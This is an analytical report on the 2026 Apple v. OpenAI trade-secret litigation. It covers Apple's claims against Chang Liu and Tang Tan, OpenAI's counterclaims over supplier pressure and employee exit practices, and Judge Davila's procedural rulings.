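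Apple denied trying to suppress competition in the manufacture of AI devices. Le Fil IA's *Pratiques anticoncurrentielles, pressions sur les fournisseurs* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article in the French newspaper La Tribune, reports that Apple also said its partners are free to work with rivals as long as they respect Apple's patents. The summary may have narrowed a broader phrase such as "intellectual property", because patents are public and the dispute is about secrets. If suppliers are free to work with rivals, Apple's messages to them should show it.

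What OpenAI must prove depends on whether it had a contract with the supplier, and press accounts differ on this point. To prove interference with a contract, OpenAI must show that a contract existed, that Apple knew of it and acted to disrupt it, and that OpenAI lost something as a result. Gulf News reports that the supplier dropped "planned work", and Le Monde Informatique likewise describes a collaboration still under consideration. Le Fil IA, however, reports that a supplier left its contract under threat. If the two companies had signed nothing, OpenAI would have to claim interference with a prospective business relationship. Under California law, it would then also have to show that Apple's conduct was wrongful in itself and did not merely hurt a competitor. A large customer may generally bargain hard and choose its suppliers, so OpenAI would have to identify a threat that some other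 law forbids.

OpenAI's broader theory is about buying power. It argues that Apple cannot lawfully use its power over suppliers and engineers to shut out rival buyers and employers, according to a passage given in Ukrainian in *OpenAI стверджує, що Apple тиснула на постачальників* (Сизов, 2026). This is close to an antitrust argument, although Faisal's list of legal grounds includes no federal antitrust claim. California's unfair competition law gives OpenAI a way to make it. When one competitor sues another under that law, the courts ask whether the conduct violates antitrust law or its spirit, or otherwise significantly threatens competition. Losing one supplier would not be enough if several others could do the same work at a similar price. OpenAI's case would be much stronger if only two or three factories could make the part and Apple had influence over all of them.

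OpenAI will find it hard to prove the alleged threats. A supplier's remark to OpenAI that it feared Apple can help show that fear, but a court would generally want direct evidence before finding that Apple had threatened the supplier. The people who received the alleged threats still depend on Apple for work, and many electronics manufacturers are in mainland China, Taiwan or elsewhere in Asia, where an American court cannot easily compel testimony. OpenAI's best source may therefore be Apple, which would have to hand over relevant messages between its operations staff and the suppliers.

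### The alleged trap for departing employees

OpenAI first raised the practices behind its employment claim as a defense. On 31 August it told the court that the dispute was "a mess of Apple's own making" and blamed Apple's workplace policies and exit procedures for former employees' access to Apple's files, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI has rejected Apple’s allegations that former employees misappropriated trade secrets*. In November OpenAI argued that the same practices were unlawful and that Apple should be held responsible for them.

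According to OpenAI, the trap begins when Apple encourages its staff to work on their personal Apple devices and accounts. iCloud, Apple's online storage service, can copy documents between those devices automatically, so work files end up among personal ones. When employees leave for a new job, OpenAI says, Apple prevents them from separating the two in an orderly way, so they leave with Apple files they may not know they have. OpenAI also says that Apple continues to access former employees' devices and accounts, which lets it "monitor and ensnare" those who join competitors.

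OpenAI said in its filing that Apple can therefore accuse "virtually any departing employee, and their new employer" of theft, according to CBS News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets* (2026). OpenAI called the arrangement a trap that Apple can spring when it wants to slow a potential competitor. It compared working for Apple to joining the Hotel California from the Eagles song, where guests can check out but never leave.

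The allegation has two parts that need different evidence. The first is that Apple's practices leave work files in private accounts, which Apple's written policies, its exit checklists and the experience of other former employees could establish fairly easily. The second is that Apple designed the practices to catch people, which is much harder to show. Apple sells phones, computers and online storage, so it is not surprising that its staff use them for both work and personal matters. The practices also put Apple's own secrets at risk, and a company worried about leaks would take that risk on purpose only if it wanted lawsuits very badly.

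The press coverage gives one specific example, Chang Liu, whose personal messages Apple allegedly monitored after he left. One engineer's experience cannot establish a general practice. Apple has sued only two of the roughly 400 people who moved to OpenAI, a small number if it could accuse nearly anyone. OpenAI would reply that suing two people is enough to make other engineers hesitate to leave. That may well be true, but OpenAI would need testimony from people who stayed at Apple because they were afraid.

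An Apple spokesperson responded on 27 November that the company's lawsuit concerns OpenAI employees who were "deliberately stealing, accessing, and using" its confidential information, and is "not about inadvertent retention". If Apple proves that someone went looking for files after leaving, it will not help OpenAI much that other files reached a private account by accident. Accidental copying would explain a forgotten folder much better than a download made months later.

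The argument could still help OpenAI even if it loses the counterclaim. If Apple encouraged staff to store secrets in private accounts and then made them hard to remove, that would weaken its claim to have taken reasonable measures to protect them, though Apple can point to its other precautions. OpenAI has a reason to raise these facts now because they would be relevant to both companies' claims. The federal rules also require a defendant to bring any counterclaim that arises from the same events as the plaintiff's case, or risk losing it.

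This argument is in some tension with the accusation against the returning employee. OpenAI treats Apple's files in a private account as a predictable accident, but treats its own files in one as evidence of theft. It can respond that he allegedly sent its files out himself, many of them about an unreleased device and some on his last day, whereas iCloud may copy a file without anyone deciding to take it. OpenAI's two positions are therefore consistent as long as its logs record deliberate transfers. If some of the hundred files turn out to be automatic copies, his lawyers or Apple's could make the same argument OpenAI makes here.

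OpenAI also objects to Apple's employee contracts. Constantin reports that OpenAI complains they treat almost everything workers learn as secret. The contracts also bar departing employees from recruiting former colleagues for one year. Some California decisions support OpenAI. In *AMN Healthcare v. Aya Healthcare* (2018), a state appeals court struck down a clause that barred former employees from recruiting colleagues for at least a year, though an older decision, *Loral v. Moyes* (1985), had upheld a similar one. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), another panel refused to enforce confidentiality terms so broad that they worked as a ban on competing. Winning this point could limit Apple's claims for breach of contract. It would not affect Apple's DTSA claims in the same way, because the DTSA protects actual trade secrets regardless of how broadly a contract defines confidential information.

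### Apple's statement and its formal answer

Apple called the counterclaims "a transparent attempt to distract" from the substance of its lawsuit. In a fuller version of the statement, which Inquisitr quotes from CBS News, Apple said the court had "already ordered" OpenAI to stop using Apple's confidential information. Gulf News and Constantin describe the same event as a promise OpenAI made in October, after Judge Davila had said he was likely to grant an injunction. The descriptions could both be accurate, because an agreement between the parties becomes a court order if the judge signs it. But Apple's wording makes it sound more as if OpenAI had fought the point and lost.

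The statement went to reporters and has no legal effect. Apple has 21 days to respond in court, until 18 December, unless the judge or the parties extend the deadline. It can delay its answer, as OpenAI did, by asking Davila to dismiss some or all of the counterclaims. If it answers, it must admit or deny each allegation, or state that it lacks the knowledge to do either. Apple could plausibly say that it does not know what the man sent to his own phone in June, but it would be harder to claim ignorance of a July meeting of its own senior staff. A formal answer would therefore be the first document in which Apple has to tell the court whether that meeting took place.

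## Apple's case against Chang Liu

Apple's accusation against Chang Liu is the closest counterpart to OpenAI's accusation against the returning employee, since both concern an engineer who allegedly took confidential files while moving between the two companies. Apple has made more of its evidence public, because it sued Liu by name in July and obtained one of his laptops in August. Apple had strong evidence from the start that Liu took files, but before examining the laptop it had only weak evidence that OpenAI received or used them.

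### Taking: the second laptop and the network storage

Liu worked at Apple for eight years as an electrical engineer on the iPhone and left on 22 January 2026. Apple says he did not answer when it asked him to schedule an exit interview, sign a confidentiality reminder and confirm that he had returned his devices. He allegedly kept at least one Apple laptop. According to the complaint, within hours of leaving he told a colleague still at Apple, "I still have another computer", and planned to use it to look up Apple information to discuss with her that evening. She joined OpenAI in April and is not a defendant.

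On about 9 February Liu tried to open Apple's network storage, a cloud service where engineers keep project files. A flaw in the login system let him in. "LOL, I found out I can access the [network storage], so funny," he wrote to the colleague, who answered, "I'm ready." Over the next several weeks he allegedly downloaded dozens of presentations, spreadsheets and other files, many of them marked confidential. One was a compilation of more than a thousand pages about work he and others had done at Apple.

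Apple's main example is a presentation on how it makes and tests the main circuit boards in its devices. The presentation explains the test procedures, the data engineers collect and how to interpret the results, with photographs. It also lists the test equipment and the faults each machine can find. A competitor could buy the same machines, but would have to learn by experience which ones it needs and what their readings mean. That knowledge would be useful for almost any electronic device, so the presentation could help OpenAI even though it is building a speaker, not a phone.

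Apple's evidence for the downloads comes from its server logs, which record who opened the storage, and from Liu's messages to the colleague, which it found on Apple-issued laptops. Apple does not claim that Liu created the flaw, and his surprise in the "LOL" message suggests that he hadn't expected to get in. But he probably knew that he shouldn't still have access, since he found it funny that he did.

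### The messages OpenAI published

On 3 August OpenAI replied publicly in *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026), which includes messages between Liu and Apple employees from 22 January to 5 March. OpenAI offered the messages as proof that Apple staff had asked him to help find information after he left.

The messages show that on Liu's last day and the day after, someone Apple describes as his former manager was copying work files from a laptop signed in to Liu's personal iCloud account. Liu offered to leave the account connected for as long as the manager needed it, but suggested signing out of his text messages because "my new company stuff" might appear there. The manager signed out of the account on 30 January and told Liu he had not kept a copy of its contents.

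The manager also asked Liu technical questions on 26 January, 13 February and 5 March. Liu answered some from memory, named people who might know more and, on 5 March, said which team folder held a diagram of the power circuits. Another Apple employee on that thread called it "highly irregular" and asked to leave it. The manager then moved the discussion inside Apple.

These exchanges weaken Apple's portrayal of Liu as someone who simply ignored the exit process. He helped his manager with the handover, although he did not reply to the people responsible for exit interviews. The exchanges also show that at least one Apple employee was willing to discuss confidential projects with someone who had left for a competitor.

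The messages do much less to explain the downloads. Apple told the court on 19 August that the messages offered "an innocent explanation for conduct the Complaint does not accuse", according to 9to5Mac's *Apple hits back at OpenAI’s bid to dismiss lawsuit*. Apple had sued Liu for entering the network storage and downloading files while he was developing hardware for OpenAI, which it said nobody at Apple had approved. It had not sued him for answering his manager's questions or for letting Apple staff into his iCloud account.

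The dates support Apple on this point. OpenAI published no messages between 30 January and 13 February, and Liu first got into the storage about 9 February. No one asks him to look there in the published January messages. The later requests might account for some of his visits. For example, he answered the question of 5 March within twelve minutes, and could have opened the folder to check that the diagram was there. The requests would not explain why he needed a thousand-page compilation.

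The second laptop is also unexplained. The messages appear to concern a computer that Liu left with his manager, while Apple alleges that he kept another one.

By the end of August OpenAI had given the court a broader explanation, that Liu had opened Apple's documents "on behalf of Apple employees, for Apple work purposes" (Welch, 2026, *Apple Accuses OpenAI of Destroying Evidence in Exchange of Barbs*). The colleague he wrote to in February could be one of those employees, because she worked at Apple until 16 April and he sent her links to files in the storage. But she had her own access to Apple's network and did not need him to download anything. Apple also alleges that he told her how to copy files "to avoid trouble with the security team" and asked her to switch to LINE, a private messaging app. Two people doing ordinary work for Apple would have had little reason to take those precautions.

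### iCloud and the exit procedures

OpenAI's other defense is that Apple's own practices leave work files in former employees' personal iCloud accounts, an argument it later turned into a counterclaim. In its filing of 31 August, OpenAI also complains that departing employees get too little time to hand over files and devices, and that their old teams keep asking them for help, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI calls trade secret dispute ‘a mess of Apple’s own making’*. OpenAI had already argued in August that Apple could not turn "the foreseeable consequences of its own systems and policies" into evidence of theft, as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI tells the court Apple’s trade-secret case is “a mess”*.

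Liu's messages support some of this. His personal account held work files, including documents other people had shared with him, and his manager was still trying to copy them the day after Liu left. If Apple later found stray documents there, that alone would prove little.

The network storage is a separate system, however, and automatic copying cannot explain files that Liu allegedly chose and downloaded from it over several weeks. OpenAI says he had access because Apple commonly fails to shut off former employees' accounts. Apple calls the flaw rare and says that the few other people it affected do not appear to have taken anything. Apple's access records should show how many former employees could still get in. A handful would suggest an isolated bug, but hundreds would give OpenAI a serious argument that Apple was not taking reasonable measures to protect its files.

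9to5Mac pointed out that OpenAI might then win even if Apple proved that OpenAI had used the files. AppleInsider's *It's not our fault if you can't keep trade secrets* (2026), written after the site consulted an attorney, concluded that the defense would probably not work out well for OpenAI. That seems likelier, given Apple's other precautions. Even a successful defense would not end the case against Liu. His employment agreement covers confidential information generally, and Apple alleges that he broke it whether or not a given file is legally a trade secret.

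### Receipt: what reached OpenAI

Liu already worked at OpenAI when he downloaded the files, but that does not prove that OpenAI received them. He could have kept them on his own computer without showing them to anyone at work.

In July Apple had only indirect evidence on this point. It alleged that the colleague sent Liu regular updates on confidential projects and suppliers while Liu was designing hardware for OpenAI, and that he told her which Apple material to study for her OpenAI interview after another candidate "fumbled" questions about an unreleased product. Apple believes Liu downloaded some information for her to review. She could have repeated it to the interviewers, but the complaint does not describe what she told them.

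Apple obtained Liu's MacBook about six weeks after it sued, according to Gizmodo's *Apple Claims Former Employee Stole Trade Secrets for OpenAI*, and reported the first results of its examination on 31 August. One finding was that Liu "and others at OpenAI were well-aware" of his access to the storage. 9to5Mac's *Apple reveals ‘shocking evidence’ from ex-employee’s MacBook in OpenAI suit* includes this passage and the other findings.

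This could be very damaging to OpenAI, depending on who the others were. The colleague knew about the access in February, when she still worked at Apple, and she has since joined OpenAI. If Apple means only her and one or two of Liu's friends, it has shown only that some engineers kept his secret. Apple would have a much stronger case against OpenAI if a manager there knew that Liu was reading Apple's files and let him continue.

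The companies also dispute what OpenAI knew. Apple says OpenAI never answered its February warning. OpenAI replied that Apple's outside lawyer had confused two Asian surnames and emailed the wrong person, and it published the emails.

The emails support only part of that account. On 23 February the lawyer emailed OpenAI's general counsel a letter about former Apple employees who had kept confidential information. Minutes later he sent a second email thanking the general counsel for a phone call that never took place. The next day he explained that he had meant the second email for a former Apple employee with a similar name, who had phoned him, but he did not say that the first had gone to the wrong person.

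OpenAI also says Apple told it that Apple was "resolving any issues". In the lawyer's email, that phrase describes the former employee's offer to cooperate with Apple and is not an assurance to OpenAI that the matter was closed. Still, the emails contain no sign that Apple mentioned Liu, and OpenAI says Apple did not raise the lawsuit's specific allegations or contact it again for five months. The letter gave OpenAI a reason to check what its recruits had brought with them, but OpenAI probably did not learn from it what Liu was doing.

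### Use: the schematic and the AI agent

When Apple sued, Stanford law professor Mark Lemley said it would be "a problem for OpenAI" if its recruits had taken confidential documents and OpenAI was using them, according to Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026). At the time, Apple could only infer that OpenAI was using them because Liu was designing hardware while he downloaded files.

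Apple says it found evidence on the MacBook that Liu downloaded a confidential circuit schematic, a diagram of a circuit's components and connections, and in March loaded it into LTspice, a program that simulates how a circuit will behave. According to iPhone in Canada's *Apple Claims Former Employee Trained OpenAI Bot on Apple Secrets* (2026), this was part of his work on power conversion for OpenAI. Liu had run the simulation on a Mac mini, which later synced to the MacBook through iCloud. Apple therefore found its best evidence with the help of the same mixing of accounts that OpenAI blames for accidental copying.

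Liu also used an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, to run the simulations. "In the past hour, my agent learned how to run LTspice," he wrote, and said it could read the results and "tune compensation parameter". In a power circuit, compensation means adjusting the feedback that keeps the voltage steady when demand changes. Finding good settings can take an engineer a long time, and a proven Apple design would be a useful starting point.

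Apple argues that an AI agent or model that learns from a trade secret "may create irreversible and continually propagating uses". The quoted messages do not show that this happened. Liu wrote that the agent had learned to operate a program, which an agent can do by trial and error or by saving notes, without any change to the underlying model. The model itself would learn from the schematic only if someone later trained it on the agent's records. If no one did, OpenAI could find and delete the notes, scripts and conversation logs. These records also matter to whether OpenAI received any of the schematic, because parts of it may have ended up on OpenAI's servers if the agent ran there.

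If Apple's account is accurate, the simulation looks like use of the circuit even if OpenAI never copied it into a product. OpenAI says the Apple documents Liu opened "are irrelevant" to his work for it, but it filed that statement the same day as Apple's filing, so its lawyers may not have had a chance to respond to the new findings. To support its position, OpenAI would need to explain why Liu was simulating an Apple circuit in March. He might have been answering a question from Apple, since his former manager asked him about power circuits that month, or trying out the agent on a design he already knew. The first explanation would help OpenAI a good deal, though the manager's published question did not require a simulation. Trying out the agent would be a weaker explanation, because testing a tool for OpenAI with Apple's schematic could still benefit OpenAI.

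How Liu got the schematic also matters. Apple says he downloaded the one he simulated, and it should be able to confirm that from its server logs. But the messages OpenAI published include a redaction from 13 February labeled as an Apple schematic, which suggests that Liu's former manager sent him one. If it was the same schematic, Apple would have more trouble arguing that Liu obtained it by improper means, although he still would have had no permission to use it at OpenAI.

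The laptop evidence about Apple's engineering tools is much weaker than the other findings. Apple says Liu mentioned using a tool and related software at OpenAI that had the same names as Apple's internal tools. Daring Fireball's *Apple Reveals Forensic Evidence From Chang Liu’s MacBook in OpenAI Lawsuit* (2026) noted that Apple seemed to have found only references to the tool in his messages, and no copy of it. Apple itself called this "potential" misappropriation. Former Apple engineers could have written a replacement at OpenAI and given it the name they were used to. Comparing the two programs' code would show whether anyone had copied Apple's.

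### Wiped devices and destroyed evidence

Apple also says it found on the MacBook that Liu, after learning of its internal investigation, sent an OpenAI colleague instructions for destroying evidence, and that she confirmed she would follow them. Gizmodo dates the discussion to June, the month before Apple sued, and identifies her as the colleague who had left Apple in April.

Apple went further in its brief and claimed that OpenAI was destroying crucial evidence, Welch reported. The finding alone does not show this. It describes an exchange between two employees, with no sign that a manager or lawyer at OpenAI had told them to delete anything, and her promise to delete data does not prove that she did. Apple also complained that the defendants had chosen not to inspect the MacBook before offering the court "theories that the device's data disproves". This criticism of their diligence is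 less serious than an accusation of destroying evidence.

The timing could still hurt Liu, because people have to preserve relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit, which may be well before anyone files one. Under the federal rules, if someone loses electronic evidence he should have kept and it can't be replaced, the judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. If he destroyed it to keep it from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to presume it was unfavorable to him.

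Apple's own servers hold the logs of the downloads, but wiping Liu's devices could remove the evidence of what he did with the files afterwards. Apple therefore asked for the Mac mini as well. *Apple challenges OpenAI’s forensic analysis in trade secrets case* (Mendes, 2026) reports that in September Apple also wanted its own experts to examine the forensic images that OpenAI and the other defendants had relied on. A forensic image is a complete copy of a device's storage, which may include traces of deleted files. Without the images, Apple could read the defendants' conclusions but could not check whether their experts had missed something.

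The companies were still arguing over evidence in October, when each accused the other of introducing new material, according to AppleInsider's *Don't change the subject, Apple tells OpenAI over its lawsuit* (2026). Judge Davila called Apple's concerns about preserving some of the evidence "well-taken" when he ordered early discovery, Law360 reported.

Liu has also given the court a declaration, a written statement signed under penalty of perjury. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) links to its earlier coverage of the declaration, which concerns wiping devices and experimenting with AI. The declaration carries more weight than a lawyer's argument because Liu can be punished for lying in it, but as a defendant he has an obvious interest in the outcome. Apple can check his account against the dates each device was erased, the files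 still on the Mac mini and the agent's records of what it simulated.

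## Apple's case against Tang Tan and OpenAI's recruiting

Apple alleges that Tang Tan and his colleagues got its secrets in the normal course of business, by interviewing Apple engineers and approaching Apple's suppliers. These claims do not depend on a kept laptop or a flaw in a login system. OpenAI could describe Liu as a rogue engineer, but it would struggle to say the same of Tan, its chief hardware officer, who was allegedly doing this as part of his job.

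Most of Apple's evidence about recruiting comes from messages left on Apple-issued devices. These show what recruiters and candidates wrote, but not what anyone said in interviews. OpenAI responded in August that Tan "has always been clear with the team" that it must not use other companies' confidential information. This defense would be strongest if Tan put the instruction in writing before Apple sued and the interviewers followed it.

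### Code names in interviews

According to the complaint, Tan asked an Apple employee "What's the plan[?]" for an unannounced product, using its internal code name. Another candidate took screenshots and downloaded files about a highly confidential project in the hours before an interview with Tan, who then asked about that project. Apple also says an earlier candidate "fumbled" Tan's questions before Liu helped his colleague prepare.

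A code name by itself is not much of a secret. OpenAI referred the court to a website that lists Apple's code names, according to MacRumors' *Apple Fires Back at OpenAI's Bid to Toss Trade Secrets Suit*, presumably to show that outsiders know them. Tan would also have learned many of them at Apple. But he had left by the time he co-founded io in 2024. If he used a name that Apple adopted after he left and that no website had published, someone must have told him.

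OpenAI says Tan followed industrywide recruiting standards, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Asks Judge to Toss Apple’s Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026). In a brief quoted in 9to5Mac's *OpenAI renews push to get Apple’s trade secret theft lawsuit tossed*, it also objects that in Apple's account a question about a project "becomes assumed receipt of trade-secret information." This is a real gap in the complaint, which does not say what any candidate told Tan. A candidate who declined to answer gave OpenAI nothing, but the one who downloaded files just before the interview seems to have expected to discuss them.

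The question itself could still matter, because the DTSA counts inducing someone to break a duty of secrecy as an improper means. A lawyer interviewed by the Daily Journal said the analysis depends on the asker's intentions and on whether the asker knows the information is confidential. Tan worked at Apple for 24 years and signed its confidentiality agreement, so he could hardly claim he didn't know.

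Employers need to ask engineers about their work. In *Apple v. OpenAI*, the law firm MBHB expected OpenAI to cite the dismissal of xAI's suit against the company, which also involved questions about a candidate's previous work. OpenAI can more easily defend asking how an engineer solved a heating problem, which tests her skill, than asking about the plan for an unreleased product, which reveals much less about her skill and much more about Apple.

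### "Actual parts" for "show and tell"

OpenAI asked candidates to prepare a "Technical Deep Dive" about their work, with "slides (required)", and to bring "CAD/design artifacts" and "prototypes". CAD files are the computer drawings engineers use to develop a product. Interviewers also asked for "Actual parts" from Apple to use in "show and tell" sessions. The requests covered batteries, main circuit boards, metal shields, and housings and back glass "in different colours". One candidate was surprised that people had brought such parts, because he "didn't know we could take those from the office."

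His remark suggests that some candidates did bring parts, which a request alone would not show. It does not show whether the parts came from products already on sale.

According to iClarified (2026), OpenAI told the court that Tan had asked for "shipped" parts, and that this was a common and innocuous way for applicants to discuss past work. This is a good answer for the parts themselves, since anyone can buy an iPhone and take out the battery.

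According to 9to5Mac, Apple replied that Tan had asked one employee for "some parts [she] worked on", and that nobody needs a show and tell for widely available products. The argument about show and tell is weak, since an engineer might well use a finished product to explain which part of it she designed. The meaning of Tan's request depends on the rest of the conversation. If he wrote "shipped" in the same exchange, Apple quoted him selectively. Even if he did, a candidate could disclose a secret by explaining which earlier versions of the part had failed, and why.

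The written instructions are harder for OpenAI to defend, because Apple does not sell its CAD files or prototypes. A recruiter could ask for them innocently if the same instructions told candidates to leave out anything confidential. OpenAI gave the court its interview guide, which would be valuable evidence if it contains that warning. Apple says it has seen no sign that OpenAI tried to prevent disclosures, but Apple was not present at the interviews.

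Two trade secret lawyers discussed the interviews in *Apple's trade secret attack on OpenAI* (Biermann, 2026), which was published before OpenAI gave its explanation. Matthew Kohel of Saul Ewing described the requests for prototypes and files as "a profound compliance failure". Patricia Dyck of Cybernetic Meadow Law thought OpenAI had probably recorded or transcribed the interviews. If it did, those records could supply the evidence missing from Apple's complaint or show that there is none.

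### The "Need to Know" document

Apple also accuses OpenAI of helping recruits avoid scrutiny as they left. It says Tan "improperly retained or obtained" a "Need to Know" document for Apple managers that describes the security checks on departing employees. OpenAI staff allegedly called it "a checklist that Tang put together" and shared it with recruits before they gave notice. Apple says they also advised recruits not to name their next employer, told them they "won't sign anything at the exit interview", and asked to hear "asap" if Apple wanted a signature.

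OpenAI says Tan kept the document so that new hires would follow Apple's procedures correctly, according to Cult of Mac's *Apple urges judge not to dismiss its trade secrets lawsuit against OpenAI*. This is partly plausible, because a recruit who knows what to return is less likely to arrive with an Apple laptop, which would also benefit OpenAI. But a recruit who knows which forensic checks to expect can also prepare for them, and the advice about signatures doesn't help a recruit comply.

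Apple does not identify anyone who used the document to hide files. It describes a recent pattern of employees leaving for OpenAI without giving two weeks' notice and ignoring Apple's security staff. This fits awkwardly with another of its complaints, that OpenAI told recruits how to avoid the "dreaded walk out", in which Apple removes departing employees immediately. Recruits who avoided it would stay for the usual two weeks.

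Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, told the Daily Journal that California law lets a company hire many of a competitor's employees and coach them through their departure, which "may actually be part of good business practice". His reasoning follows from the state's protection of people who change jobs. OpenAI can hire hundreds of Apple's engineers and advise them on how to resign if those engineers are free to join it. Lemley distinguished this from taking confidential documents and using them at OpenAI.

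The checklist is arguably on the wrong side of that distinction, since it is an Apple document. Still, Apple may struggle to prove that it is a trade secret. Knowing how Apple conducts an exit interview does not help anyone build a speaker, so keeping the document secret may have little economic value. Apple's contract claim looks stronger here because Tan's agreement, like Liu's, covered confidential information generally. Apple would still need to prove that he took the document with him, and its phrase "retained or obtained" suggests that it did not know in July how he got it.

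### The metal-finishing process

Apple says it spent years developing a multi-step metal-finishing process that gives its products their look and feel. A company that does industrial design work and experiments for Apple performs the process and, according to Apple, may not do so for anyone else. Apple alleges that OpenAI, alone or through io, got this company to use the process for OpenAI by misleading it into thinking Apple had agreed.

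If true, this is the most serious of the recruiting and supplier allegations, because OpenAI would have received pieces of metal made using Apple's process. The DTSA treats deception as an improper means of acquiring a trade secret. Apple could ask the partner for its orders, samples and emails instead of having to work out what a candidate had said in an interview.

The complaint is vague about who misled the partner. It alleges that former Apple executives at OpenAI, including Tan, knew of the partner's restrictions, but does not allege that Tan spoke to the partner. An engineer at the partner might also have mistakenly assumed that an executive he knew from Apple still had Apple's approval, even if nobody told him so. The partner's account also warrants some caution, because the partner would have broken its contract with Apple if it had known that Apple had not agreed.

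OpenAI's public rebuttal of 3 August does not mention metal finishing. In court, OpenAI questioned whether all "supplier relationships" are confidential, and Apple replied that this trivialized its secrets. OpenAI's argument may work against the allegation that it approached a supplier of power and battery technology with questions only an Apple insider would know to ask. The supplier's identity may be widely known, and a well-informed question need not disclose anything. But the argument is a poor answer to the metal-finishing claim, which concerns a process rather than a supplier relationship. A better defense would be evidence that the partner used a standard technique, or one it had developed itself.

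### Apple's warning in February

Apple says it wrote to OpenAI in February to ask what precautions it was taking, and that OpenAI "never responded". OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, did write to Apple's in-house lawyers about two hours after the mistaken email of 23 February, but he did not answer the question. He accused Apple's outside lawyer, Gabriel Gross, of "lying about speaking with me on the phone" and asked whether Apple had other counsel he could deal with.

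On 25 February, after Gross had explained the mix-up, one of Apple's in-house lawyers confirmed that Gross's firm represented Apple and invited Chang to send the firm any further questions. The published correspondence ends there. Chang had some reason to be suspicious at first, but by then he knew that the letter was genuine and whom to ask about it. Apple could also have followed up, but according to OpenAI, it did not before suing in July.

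SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Apple has acknowledged its lawyers emailed the wrong OpenAI employee. In the published emails, this was the second message, which Gross had meant for a former Apple employee named Wang. OpenAI may have learned more from the mistake than Apple intended. The attachments listed in OpenAI's post include a letter to Wang and three exhibits, which match what Gross said he was sending in the second message. If they are the same documents, Chang received details of Apple's concerns about at least one OpenAI employee.

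OpenAI also says Apple did not raise the lawsuit's specific allegations in February. Apple's complaint is consistent with this, since it describes the investigation as in its early stages at the time. OpenAI published the emails without the text of the attached letters, which would show how much Apple had told it.

Lemley told Inc. that the mistake embarrassed Apple but probably won't affect the result, according to the summary in Stanford Law School's *Apple Made 1 Small Mistake in Its Massive Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. He added that correspondence between the lawyers would not be admissible. Courts sometimes admit such a letter to show that a company had notice of a problem, so Apple may try to use it for that. The DTSA does not require a warning before a lawsuit.

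### The motion to dismiss

On 5 August the defendants asked Judge Davila to dismiss the case. They argued that Apple had not shown that it owned a protectable trade secret, had not described conduct that plausibly amounted to misappropriation, and had not shown any injury or continuing harm. Apple had called OpenAI's hardware business "rotten to its core". The defendants said the same of the complaint, and accused Apple of suing to make up for "its shortcomings in the market for talent".

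The complaint defines some secrets very broadly. Apple claims its whole way of coordinating suppliers, vendors and internal teams as "a trade secret in its own right", a description too broad to establish whether a particular conversation disclosed it. OpenAI called such descriptions "vague categories and catch-alls". Other claimed secrets are much narrower, including the circuit-board presentation that Liu allegedly downloaded and the metal-finishing process.

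Apple answered on 19 August with a 32-page brief. It cited *Quintara*, a 2025 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Under that decision, whether an owner has identified its secrets precisely enough is a question of fact, normally decided at summary judgment or trial. Apple added that describing its secrets in a public complaint would destroy them. Suing only under the DTSA and its employment contracts also helped Apple, because California's own trade secret statute makes an owner identify its secrets before discovery on them begins.

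Apple had given OpenAI a list of 104 alleged secrets on 3 August, two days before the motion, according to *Apple Now Accuses OpenAI of Taking 481 Trade Secrets, Up From 104* (Faisal, 2026). The list could not make up for defects in the complaint, because a motion to dismiss tests the complaint itself. But it weakens OpenAI's claim, which it was still making in October, that Apple could not identify anything stolen.

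The defendants made a tactical mistake by describing their innocent explanation of Tan's conduct as "at least equally plausible" as Apple's. That might persuade a jury, since Apple has to prove its case, but it does not end a lawsuit at this stage. The Ninth Circuit held in *Starr v. Baca* (2011) that a complaint survives if both sides' explanations are plausible.

Apple also objected that the defendants were relying on Liu's messages, the code-name website and the interview guide. A judge deciding such a motion generally considers only the complaint, documents the complaint relies on and facts that nobody can reasonably dispute. This material could be much more useful to OpenAI later, when Davila can weigh evidence from both sides.

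In their reply, the defendants argued that Apple had to connect each secret to a particular defendant and act. This was their best argument, at least about the interviews, where Apple could describe the questions but not the answers. They asked Davila to dismiss the case permanently, then withdrew the motion in November when OpenAI filed its counterclaims.

### The proposed new complaint

On 30 November Apple asked for permission to file an amended complaint. It now alleges that OpenAI took at least 481 trade secrets, which it called "the tip of the iceberg", according to Claims Journal's *Apple Alleges 481 Secrets Stolen by OpenAI Are ‘Tip’ of Iceberg* (2026). Apple had used the same phrase in July. *Apple Claims OpenAI Took 481 Trade Secrets in Amended Lawsuit* (Qureshi, 2026) reports that the new allegations involve hardware designs and circuit schematics, and that Apple again accuses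 OpenAI of destroying evidence.

The new complaint could change the case against Tan. In July Apple said only that he had emailed himself information about suppliers and internal summaries of the electronics industry before he left. It now says he cloned his work MacBook before joining OpenAI, Faisal reports. A clone copies the whole disk, including personal files, so making one does not show that Tan was looking for secrets, and he may have wanted a backup. But he would then have had a large store of Apple's files while building a competing hardware team, and records of which files he opened and when would matter more than his interview questions.

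Apple is unlikely to take all 481 alleged secrets to a jury. Dyck compared the case to *Waymo v. Uber*, a dispute over self-driving cars in which Waymo first listed 121 trade secrets and went to trial in 2018 over eight.

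## How the court has treated the two sides so far

Most of the procedural rulings reported so far have favored Apple. Judge Davila's orders concern what evidence Apple may see early and when the case goes to trial. He has not yet decided whether either company's claimed trade secrets qualify as trade secrets, or whether anyone misappropriated them. In October he seemed close to granting Apple an injunction, but the companies agreed on terms before he ruled.

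### The discovery order of 13 October

Apple asked for evidence earlier than the ordinary exchange would provide it. A judge can order early discovery for good cause, which generally means that one side's need for the evidence outweighs the burden on the other. Davila canceled the hearing he had planned on Apple's motion and decided it on the written arguments. He granted it in part on 13 October.

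Bot Mutiny, which has the fullest account of the order, reports that the defendants had to hand over the forensic images they had already made of devices and all the LINE messages that Chang Liu and his colleague had exchanged since 1 January. They also had to produce the documents OpenAI used to interview Apple candidates for its consumer hardware group, including checklists, scripts, and any presentations that mention Apple's technology or parts. They had 14 days, or five for anything they had already collected for the case.

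Davila also let Apple's lawyers question Liu, Tang Tan and the colleague under oath within 30 days of receiving all this material. Apple can seek testimony from a representative of OpenAI and io Products too, but Davila refused, for now, to add a fourth individual. The interview records could matter most, because they may show what candidates told Tan.

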